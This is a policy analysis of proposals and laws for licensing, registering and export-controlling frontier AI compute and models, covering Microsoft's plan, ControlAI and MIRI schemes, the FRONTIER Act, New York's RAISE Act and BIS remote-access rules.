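In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress to license the most capable AI models. A week later Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's supercomputer, backed the idea and proposed licences for data centres as well. Campaigners and researchers have since designed much stricter schemes, which would cover even server rooms with a hundred chips or fewer. None of these proposals is law. By December 2026 the main proposals in Congress put duties on developers and let the government stop a dangerous model, rather than requiring companies to get permission first.

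### Microsoft's two licences

In *Governing AI*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), set out the company's plan for a new government agency that would issue one licence for developing or deploying a "highly capable" model and another for operating the data centres behind it. The second licence was largely a way to enforce the first. Smith pointed out that model weights, unlike data centres, are trivial to move across borders.

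A developer would have to notify the agency before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test it. The agency would control the model's release based on the remaining risk, and monitoring would continue afterwards.

To get a licence, a data-centre operator would have to meet standards in four areas:

- cybersecurity
- physical security
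- "safety architecture"
- possibly, compliance with export controls

The third is vague, but Smith was more specific about AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid. He proposed that such a system run only in a licensed data centre, and that the operator have a way to intervene if the system's own safeguards failed.

Once licensed, the operator would share information about threats with the developer and the agency, help enforce export controls, and check customers' identities in sensitive cases. It might also have to report any job that looked like a large training run. A registration scheme could impose the same duties, but it couldn't keep an insecure operator out of the business.

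Developers would have a duty to "know the cloud", adapted from banks' duty to know their customers. Before training or running a powerful model, a developer would have to make sure the data centre was licensed. This would help the agency, because an operator without a licence would lose its frontier customers even without an inspection.

Smith claimed that licensed data centres "would ensure" that developers had several vendors to choose from. This is doubtful, because licensing doesn't create vendors, and OpenAI and Anthropic already rent from several providers without a licensing scheme. The plan doesn't cap the number of licences, so it might preserve that choice, but it is very unlikely to widen it.

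More importantly, he would let developers build or operate their own clouds if they met the same technical standards, and would let companies that run critical infrastructure do the same. Meta and SpaceX could therefore keep using their own clusters. Small cloud providers would be most at risk, since the cost of guards, audits and security staff doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of chips. Microsoft itself would have qualified easily, which helps explain why critics accuse such schemes of protecting incumbents.

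Smith left open how powerful a model must be to need a licence. He considered training compute an imperfect measure that probably wouldn't last, but was willing to use it at first and soon replace it with a test of capabilities. Without a specific threshold, it's impossible to tell how many companies his scheme would have covered.

In September 2026 Altman agreed with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for slower AI development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies can slow down without a licensing agency, so his agreement did not renew his 2023 request for one.

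### Three licences, starting at 100 chips

The campaign group ControlAI has proposed a licensing scheme with specific figures. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI safety institutes, which governments set up to study advanced AI, into regulators that issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who would need it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning a run above 10^25 FLOP | A plan for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that becomes too dangerous |
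| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s | Tracking of hardware and checks on customers |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Continued compliance after changes; automatic approval if the model gains no significant capability |

At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the compute licence would start at 100 H100s, a thousandth of the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110, which only required owners to report. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 100 would cost roughly $3 million.

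In 2026 this limit would require a licence from every large cloud provider and every leading developer with its own data centres. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, used about 6,200 times the limit at the end of 2025. Microsoft's Iowa supercomputer would have needed a licence when it opened in 2020. It had more than 10,000 GPUs, which would have put it at ten times the limit even if each was only a tenth as fast as an H100.

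The less obvious licence holders would be universities, banks and research hospitals. An owner of thirteen servers with eight H100s each would need a licence, whatever the servers were used for. The number of such owners is hard to estimate. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would fill 160,000 clusters of 100, but far fewer licences would be needed because so many of the chips are in much larger clusters.

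The compute limit is also very low for a scheme whose training licence starts at 10^25 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100 H100s would take 7.9 years to complete a run of that size, and finishing it in 90 days would take about 3,200. A low limit does make it harder to split a run among many small data centres, and it covers modest clusters that could run a dangerous model trained elsewhere. But ControlAI doesn't explain why it chose 10^17 FLOP per second, and a limit ten times higher would exempt many ordinary owners while still covering clusters too small to finish the run in 90 days.

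The application licence could apply to more companies than the other two combined, because it covers anyone who develops an application with a licensed model. Automatic approval would make the licence similar to registration for most of them. Changes that might make a model more capable would be harder to handle, because somebody would have to decide what counts as significant.

ControlAI would also ban some systems regardless of how much compute they used, including any that surpass humans at general tasks, can escape their environment or improve other AI. If a developer broke these rules, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies already claim that AI writes a substantial part of their code. Read literally, the ban on AI improving AI could therefore outlaw everyday work at companies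 that develop models.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They think nobody knows how to control such a system. Their draft international agreement would stop everyone from building one until somebody learns how to control it, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would run it.

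| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report the code and data beforehand, use only approved methods, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Each run in the middle band would in effect need a licence from two governments, either of which could refuse.

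The ban would apply from a compute threshold lower than that used to train some models released by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. ControlAI would not require a training licence for either.

The rules on chips are stricter still. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors could visit. The memory limit covers inference capacity that a limit in FLOP/s alone would miss. Countries would update a register of these clusters every 90 days, and would need approval to move any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

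Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because few individuals own that many. They calculate that such a cluster would take around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. That is correct at peak speed, but it would take longer at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Size of run | 16 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 181 days | 29 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 289 days |
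| 10^25 FLOP | 50 years | 7.9 years |

The owner of an undeclared cluster just within the limit would need five years to break the main ban but only about six months to break the ban on further training, so small clusters aren't completely safe to ignore.

Better algorithms would weaken the limits over time. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so after two years a run of about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP would match one that had previously taken 10^24. Sixteen H100s could complete the smaller run in roughly 200 days. The technical body could lower the thresholds, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Its designers admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the limits last.

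Like the Baruch Plan, the agreement would put a technology's dangerous ingredients under international control. Baruch opposed letting countries veto punishment for violations, but this agreement would give the United States and China each a veto over the technical body and require both to approve surprise inspections. Neither country is likely to join on less favourable terms, but either could use these powers to hide its own violations from the joint inspectors. The proposal assumes that both countries would keep spying on each other as a safeguard.

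The agreement's designers also accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect fairly soon. For someone who thinks it is a century away, the agreement would mean decades of surveillance and the loss of useful AI for very little benefit. The designers say that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist.

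### What an American licence would have to settle

Herbert Hoover's radio rules collapsed in 1926 because Congress had never given him the power to make them. An AI agency would face the same challenge if it refused licences without clear authority in law. Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national security, to make AI companies report to the government. The power to require reports doesn't include the power to refuse permission, so a licensing scheme would almost certainly need a new Act of Congress.

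That Act would have to specify which activities need a licence. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, divides the process into acquiring hardware, training a model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Congress could instead require a single licence at the start, or a single licence for release that also depended on how the developer had trained the model. Licensing only the release would be simpler, but a foreign government could steal a model from a badly protected data centre long before its developer applied to release it.

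Congress would also have to choose an agency to issue the licences. The Commerce Department has experience with export controls on chips, while the Energy Department has its own supercomputers and experience handling nuclear secrets. A new agency could specialise in AI, but it would have to recruit from the industry that employs most of the experts. Gregory Smith thinks speed may matter most.

He wants licence holders to protect their models from theft, test them during and after training, and monitor them in use. An inspector can check locks, access records and customer files, but tests for dangerous capabilities are much less reliable, and developers still discover abilities in their models after release. An agency deciding whether a model was safe would therefore rely heavily on judgement, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does when it decides what counts as "adequate protection".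 This makes a data-centre licence easier to justify than a model licence, at least if its purpose is to prevent theft.

A company that the agency turned down would want a quick appeal. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, it could normally ask a court to review a final refusal. But judges would mainly ask whether the agency had followed the law and acted reasonably, and they could do little to speed up a slow licensing review. An 18-month limit like the NRC's would be of little use to a developer whose training run takes a month. A licensing law would need much shorter deadlines and would have to specify what happens when the agency misses one.

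Revocation would be hardest to use against the largest providers. If Amazon or Microsoft lost its licence, thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong would lose their service. The threat wouldn't be very credible, so the agency, like the NRC, would usually have to rely on smaller penalties, such as barring new training runs at one site or making the provider cut off a particular customer.

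### Congress at the end of 2026

Licensing once had support from both parties. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for licences for advanced models. The main House bill of 2026 relies mostly on measures other than licensing.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties depend on a developer's finances over the previous 36 months:

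- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. A licensed outside organisation must also assess whether its precautions are adequate.

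The licences the bill creates are for the assessors. An assessor must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It has good reason to be strict, because it can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The bill defines catastrophic risk as involving a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

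This emergency power would let a developer go ahead unless officials found evidence of danger in time, whereas a licensing scheme makes the developer wait until officials are satisfied. An overworked licensing agency therefore delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. Under the emergency power, officials would depend heavily on the developers' own reports and the assessors' work for evidence of danger.

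A company that only rents out chips isn't a frontier developer under the bill, because it hasn't trained a model. Amazon would become one if it trained its own frontier model, but not by running data centres. Supporters see the narrow scope as a strength. In a statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, another congressman says it applies to only a "handful" of companies and leaves start-ups alone.

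The bill lets officials raise the compute and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. This protects small firms from gradually expanding regulation. But if algorithms keep improving, a developer could build a model as dangerous as those of 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

Senate negotiators were working on a similar bill in September. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not yet published a text and disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Blocking releases wouldn't by itself prevent theft during training or an accident with a model that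 a company uses only internally, both of which the FRONTIER Act's emergency power could cover.

Other lawmakers want to go further:

- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
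- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep a way to shut down their systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- Senator Maria Cantwell wants independent auditors to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release a model, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports.

Cantwell's plan comes closest to licensing the release of models. If a failed audit kept a model off the market, the auditors would have much of a licensing agency's power.

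Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill's effect on state laws is one of the main obstacles. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement.

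President Trump has dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". With about 60 per cent of the House and 56 of 100 senators, Democrats would need Republican votes to override his veto. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets.

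## Registration and customer checks for large compute

A government can identify the largest users of compute without restricting entry by requiring cloud providers to check who their biggest customers are, or by requiring cluster owners and model developers to report to it directly. President Biden ordered some requirements of both kinds in 2023, but President Trump revoked the order before the detailed rules were final. New York has since created a register of large AI developers, which takes effect in January 2027.

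### Checking the customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that companies renting out AI chips should run know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those of banks. The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations. The provider already bills by the chip-hour, so it can work out each customer's total from the hours and the type of chip.
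2. A customer heading for the threshold proves its identity with its incorporation papers, tax number, registered address and a list of directors.
3. It names its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25 per cent of it. The provider checks the names against government registries.
4. It describes in outline what the compute is for and discloses anyone it sublets to.
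5. The provider watches for use that doesn't fit the description, such as a job that looks like training when the customer had said it would only run finished models.
6. The provider reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs include money from an unclear source, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than the leading models normally need.
7. It keeps records of whom it supplied and whom it refused.

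Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of about the compute used to train GPT-4, which would have affected only a handful of models in 2023. They also wanted warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and the provider counted each H100 at its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, the limit would be 27.8 million chip-hours. A customer renting 20,000 H100s would reach the first warning after 29 days, the second after 46 and the threshold after 58. If the checks weren't complete by then, the provider would cut the customer off.

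This count errs on the side of checking too many customers. At 40 per cent utilisation, the customer would have performed only 4 × 10^25 operations by day 58. Developers also use compute for experiments, and Egan and Heim estimate that a project can use two to four times as much compute as its final training run. But they expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. Orders this large usually go through a sales team, so the provider would know about them in advance.

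For ordinary customers, the scheme is a form of registration, because they can go ahead once they have supplied the information. But Egan and Heim would require providers to have a licence to sell compute above the threshold to organisations on the Entity List, the American government's list of foreign bodies subject to export restrictions.

### What a provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give compute providers four roles:

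- As securers, they protect models and data from theft.
- As record keepers, they store information about customers and how much compute they use.
- As verifiers, they check that customers are who they claim to be and are doing what they reported.
- As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

The first three are compatible with open access. Enforcement can be too, if the provider only asks for proof that the customer has notified the government of a large training run. But if the provider must wait for the government to approve the run, the customer in effect needs a licence.

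Verification depends on how much a provider can learn without reading its customers' code or data, which cloud contracts generally forbid.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the job looks like training or inference | Yes, but the job would probably run slower |
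| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some providers collect it | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Yes, but the job would probably run slower |
| Code and training data | Not normally | Which model it is, what it learned from and which tests it passed | The provider can't normally inspect it |

A large training run in 2024 had a recognisable pattern, in which tens of thousands of chips worked at a fairly constant rate, exchanged data with each other in regular ways and had little contact with the internet. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they already often collected this kind of information to improve their services.

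In one experiment, software identified which of ten kinds of AI model a job involved with 95 per cent accuracy. A similar error rate could still produce mostly false alarms if reportable training runs were rare. Suppose a provider had 1,000 large jobs, of which ten were reportable, and its software misclassified 5 per cent of the reportable jobs and 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag nine or ten of the reportable jobs and about 50 others, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. The researchers also ran most of the test jobs themselves, and real customers' jobs are messier. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing and using the software to decide which declarations to check more closely.

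The pattern of a training job may also have become harder to recognise since 2024. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and then learns from their scores. Producing the answers is inference, so the training can look partly like ordinary use. The number of chips and hours billed is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how the model learns.

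Confidential computing might eventually reveal more. Some chips can run a job in a sealed area and produce a certificate showing, for example, that the developer ran a particular safety test, without exposing anything else about the job. Heim and colleagues said nobody had fully validated the technology for this purpose.

No outside provider is involved when a developer uses its own company's chips, as Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly do. By Epoch AI's estimates, those three used about half of the five leading developers' compute in December 2025. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house compute, but a company has little reason to report itself, so customer checks are much more useful for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their compute, than for Google. Heim and colleagues also propose outside inspections and whistleblower protection, and suggest that governments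 might license compute providers.

### The American attempts

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and owners to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The cluster rule applied only if the network connecting the machines carried more than 100 gigabits per second, which excluded loosely connected chips that would be poor at training a single model.

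The other set relied on a national emergencies law that gives the president power over dealings with foreigners. Cloud providers had to identify foreign customers who trained models above 10^26 operations and report them to the Commerce Department. American customers had to report their own training runs, but their providers didn't have to check.

A cluster well below the limit could still finish a reportable run within months, so the government could have learned about the run from the developer without having heard of the cluster.

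The Commerce Department proposed two rules in 2024. The January rule would have made American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those with no interest in AI. It was based on both Biden's order on AI and an order against cybercrime that Trump had signed in 2021. Critics complained that the rule would invade privacy and drive customers to foreign competitors while doing little to stop hackers. The narrower September rule would have required quarterly reports from the developers of large models and the owners of large clusters. Neither rule was final when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

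California's legislature also tried to regulate clusters when it passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The bill is best known for its safety duties on developers, but it also covered anyone operating a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. If a customer wanted enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, find out whether it meant to train one, and keep records. The operator would also have needed to be able to shut down the customer's use of the cluster. These requirements went further than Biden's order because they applied to American customers as well as foreign ones.

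Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It makes developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require them to register, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). It also doesn't make cluster operators check their customers.

### Registers in late 2026

The newer measures put quite different things on record.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it records |
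|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration due by 1 January 2027 | Developers |
| EU AI Act | In force | Models |
| Malaysia's disclosure requirement | Announced in November 2026 | Chip imports, and the power that sites use |
| US House bill H.R. 9183 | Before two committees | Sites |

New York's RAISE Act covers "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services through an online portal that is already open, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers include OpenAI and Anthropic. CoreWeave, which rents chips to OpenAI, would not have to register unless it trained a frontier model itself.

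A privately owned developer must list everyone who holds 5 per cent or more of it, and everyone who did in the past five years. This threshold is stricter than the 25 per cent in Egan and Heim's scheme. For publicly traded companies, the threshold is 50 per cent, according to Public.Law's copy of the statute, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Each developer must also name three contacts for officials and renew its statement every two years.

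A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. It must also pay a share of the office's costs, which Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes as a "pro rata assessment". Like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's annual fee, the assessment will depend on the regulator's budget and how many companies share the cost. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split that equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.4 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the law could cover. Developers must file and pay, but they don't have to convince an official that their model is safe before they start.

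Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. This threshold is a tenth of New York's and has no revenue test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) notes that the Commission can change it without a new Act. The EU has a separate register for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in policing and education, but registration there has little to do with training compute.

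In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Officials could compare the number of chips a site had imported with the number exporters claimed to have sent, but import records wouldn't show who was renting the chips. American export rules deal with that separately by requiring data centres to check who owns their customers.

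The American bill, H.R. 9183, is an environmental measure. Any site with AI infrastructure and a capacity above 50 megawatts would have to report publicly to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Operators could face a penalty for reports more than six months late. By Sastry and colleagues' figure for server power, 50 megawatts would run about 39,000 H100s, or fewer counting cooling, so the bill would cover much smaller sites than Biden's order did. It would give officials a list of places where someone could train a frontier model, but not the names of customers who might be training one.

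### Registering models

Registers of AI systems already exist, but most have narrow purposes. New York City began listing the algorithms its agencies use in 2019. China set up a register in 2021 for algorithms that could influence public opinion, and developers must file within ten days of publishing them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments register every frontier model before its developer releases it.

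The developer would report the model's size, training compute, data sources, general design, security measures and test results, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. It could group similar models together and give full details only for the most capable. The government would keep sensitive details confidential. A developer that didn't register would face a fine based on its turnover. Business customers would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered. This check may work better than the fine, because it would make an unregistered model hard to sell.

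McKernon and colleagues reject licensing for now because safety tests and security standards are too immature for officials to know what to demand. A register would help the government learn. But like a licence that covers only release, it would do nothing about theft or internal use of a model before its release, because the developer wouldn't have to file until then. The government would find out about the model sooner through customer checks and reports on training runs.

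### Cost, privacy and evasion

KYC for compute could become very expensive. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, though the comparison is a little unfair because banks have to check millions of customers. To reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, a customer would need about 12,900 H100s, even at peak speed. Those would cost about $400 million at the roughly $31,000 per chip that Scher and colleagues' figures imply. A provider that can rent out that many chips to one customer can afford the cost of checking who that customer is. The cost would be much harder to justify under a rule like the January 2024 one, which covered foreign customers of every size.

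Small providers could still matter because customers can split their work. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. A developer could similarly train on one provider's chips, then move the partly trained model to another's. If it used 32,000 H100s for 90 days and changed provider every nine days, each provider would count only about a quarter of the 10^26 threshold, too little to trigger even the first warning.

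Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to look at the rate of compute use as well as the total. Few customers rent 32,000 chips at once, even for nine days. Providers could also compare customer lists, although competition law may restrict what rivals can share. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest.

Privacy is a weaker objection here than for ordinary internet use, because the customers are mostly large companies and the provider already has the billing records. But the checks would collect the home addresses and identity numbers of owners, and foreign companies have reason to worry about American officials seeing records of their work. In 2022 the American government used its surveillance powers to demand access to more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts. If foreign customers moved to providers elsewhere,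 the United States would lose both business and information. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the customer's own government if that country is an ally.

### A register that nobody acts on

The usefulness of registration depends on what the government does with the information. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985 because regulators didn't enforce them. Then the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty, and reports increased sharply. Biden's order had a similar weakness, since it didn't specify how to check what developers reported or clearly authorize anyone to stop an American company's training run.

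New York at least has penalties. A developer that files nothing, or files false information, can be fined $1,000 a day, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for any company the law covers. Other violations can cost $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state can also take companies to court for not registering, but that a spokesperson wouldn't explain how. The register will probably work anyway, because companies as well known as OpenAI and Anthropic can hardly go unnoticed. Its value will depend more on the incident reports and risk assessments that the same law requires, and on whether the office has staff who can spot errors in them.

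A developer might also worry that a register is the first step towards licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that their proposal is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, yet they say a register could support licensing, mandatory off-switches and development pauses. Al Ramiah and colleagues openly want a global register of compute and customer checks as part of a system for halting large training runs. So the worry is reasonable, although any later restriction would normally need its own legal authority, as Hoover found with radio.

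In the United States, customer checks would be most useful alongside an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Officials could use a provider's records to check a developer's own account of how much compute it had used, and to identify which company could switch that compute off.

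## American export licences for AI chips and rented compute

The United States already licenses AI compute through its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who abroad may receive advanced chips, and in November 2026 it extended its control to companies that rent them. Its decisions depend mainly on a company's nationality. Whatever they plan to do with the chips, a French company can generally buy as many as it can afford, while a Chinese company needs permission.

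### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have extended licence requirements for advanced AI chip exports to every country. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it also covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

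Exceptions made the rule much lighter for some countries than for others. Close allies could import chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed largely shut out. Most of the world fell into a middle tier, where a buyer could:

- Buy up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, which is about 1,700 H100s. The exporter had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, according to JD Supra.
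- Apply for a licence to buy more. Some countries had a total allocation, and BIS would count the order against it.
- Become an approved data-centre operator by meeting security standards.

Operators from the most trusted countries could get a "universal" approval to build in several countries, but had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. According to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, such an operator could place at most 25 per cent of its AI compute outside a list of favoured countries. A company with a million H100s could therefore have put 250,000 of them in the rest of the world, where a local competitor could have bought 1,700 a year without a licence.

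The large American cloud companies would have gained most from this, because they met the nationality requirement and could spread the cost of security over far more chips. The national allocations would also have worked like the old cap on English master printers, since BIS could have rejected a qualified applicant once its country's allocation had run out.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Hogan Lovells, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes earlier protests by the chip industry and allied governments. The administration turned to deals with individual governments, beginning with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which could import large numbers of chips for selected users under strict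 security and reporting conditions. BIS did not formally repeal the rule, including its control on model weights, until November 2026.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best chips could still rent them. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As the United States tightened its limits on chip sales, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centres that rented capacity to customers in China.

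The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to close this route. BIS released it on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later, with comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

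The main control works like this:

1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries. These are China, Macau and more than 20 other places under American arms embargoes. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Singapore subsidiary doesn't escape. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing.
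2. BIS adds together the capacity of linked sites, meaning those that share work and data over a network as a single system. A provider can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings.
3. Renting through an intermediary counts too. So does a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company.
4. The supplier must obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including checks on who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier settles the doubt before shipping.
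5. A data centre that later starts serving restricted companies above the limit needs a licence itself, even if it played no part in the original import.
6. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

BIS will decide applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS hasn't explained what it will look for, or what happens to a data centre that applies and gets no licence within the 90 days.

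Compute used only for a commercial recommender system, which suggests products or posts to users, doesn't need a licence under the main control if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images or software doesn't qualify. The exception should help Chinese retailers and social-media companies, although Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule's introduction contradicts it by saying that data centres serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days. If BIS keeps the exception, it will face the problem that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report identified with atomic plants, because chips that rank shopping results could be used at other times to train a language model.

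Separately, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries too high, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. About 45 countries, including these five, now face a licence requirement on all imports of such chips, some with similar exemptions.

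### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so a data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to restricted companies without a licence. A 758th would put it over the limit of 12,000,000 TPP. The National Law Review calculates that a data centre reaches the limit with fewer chips if they are newer models.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Number that exceeds the limit |
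|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
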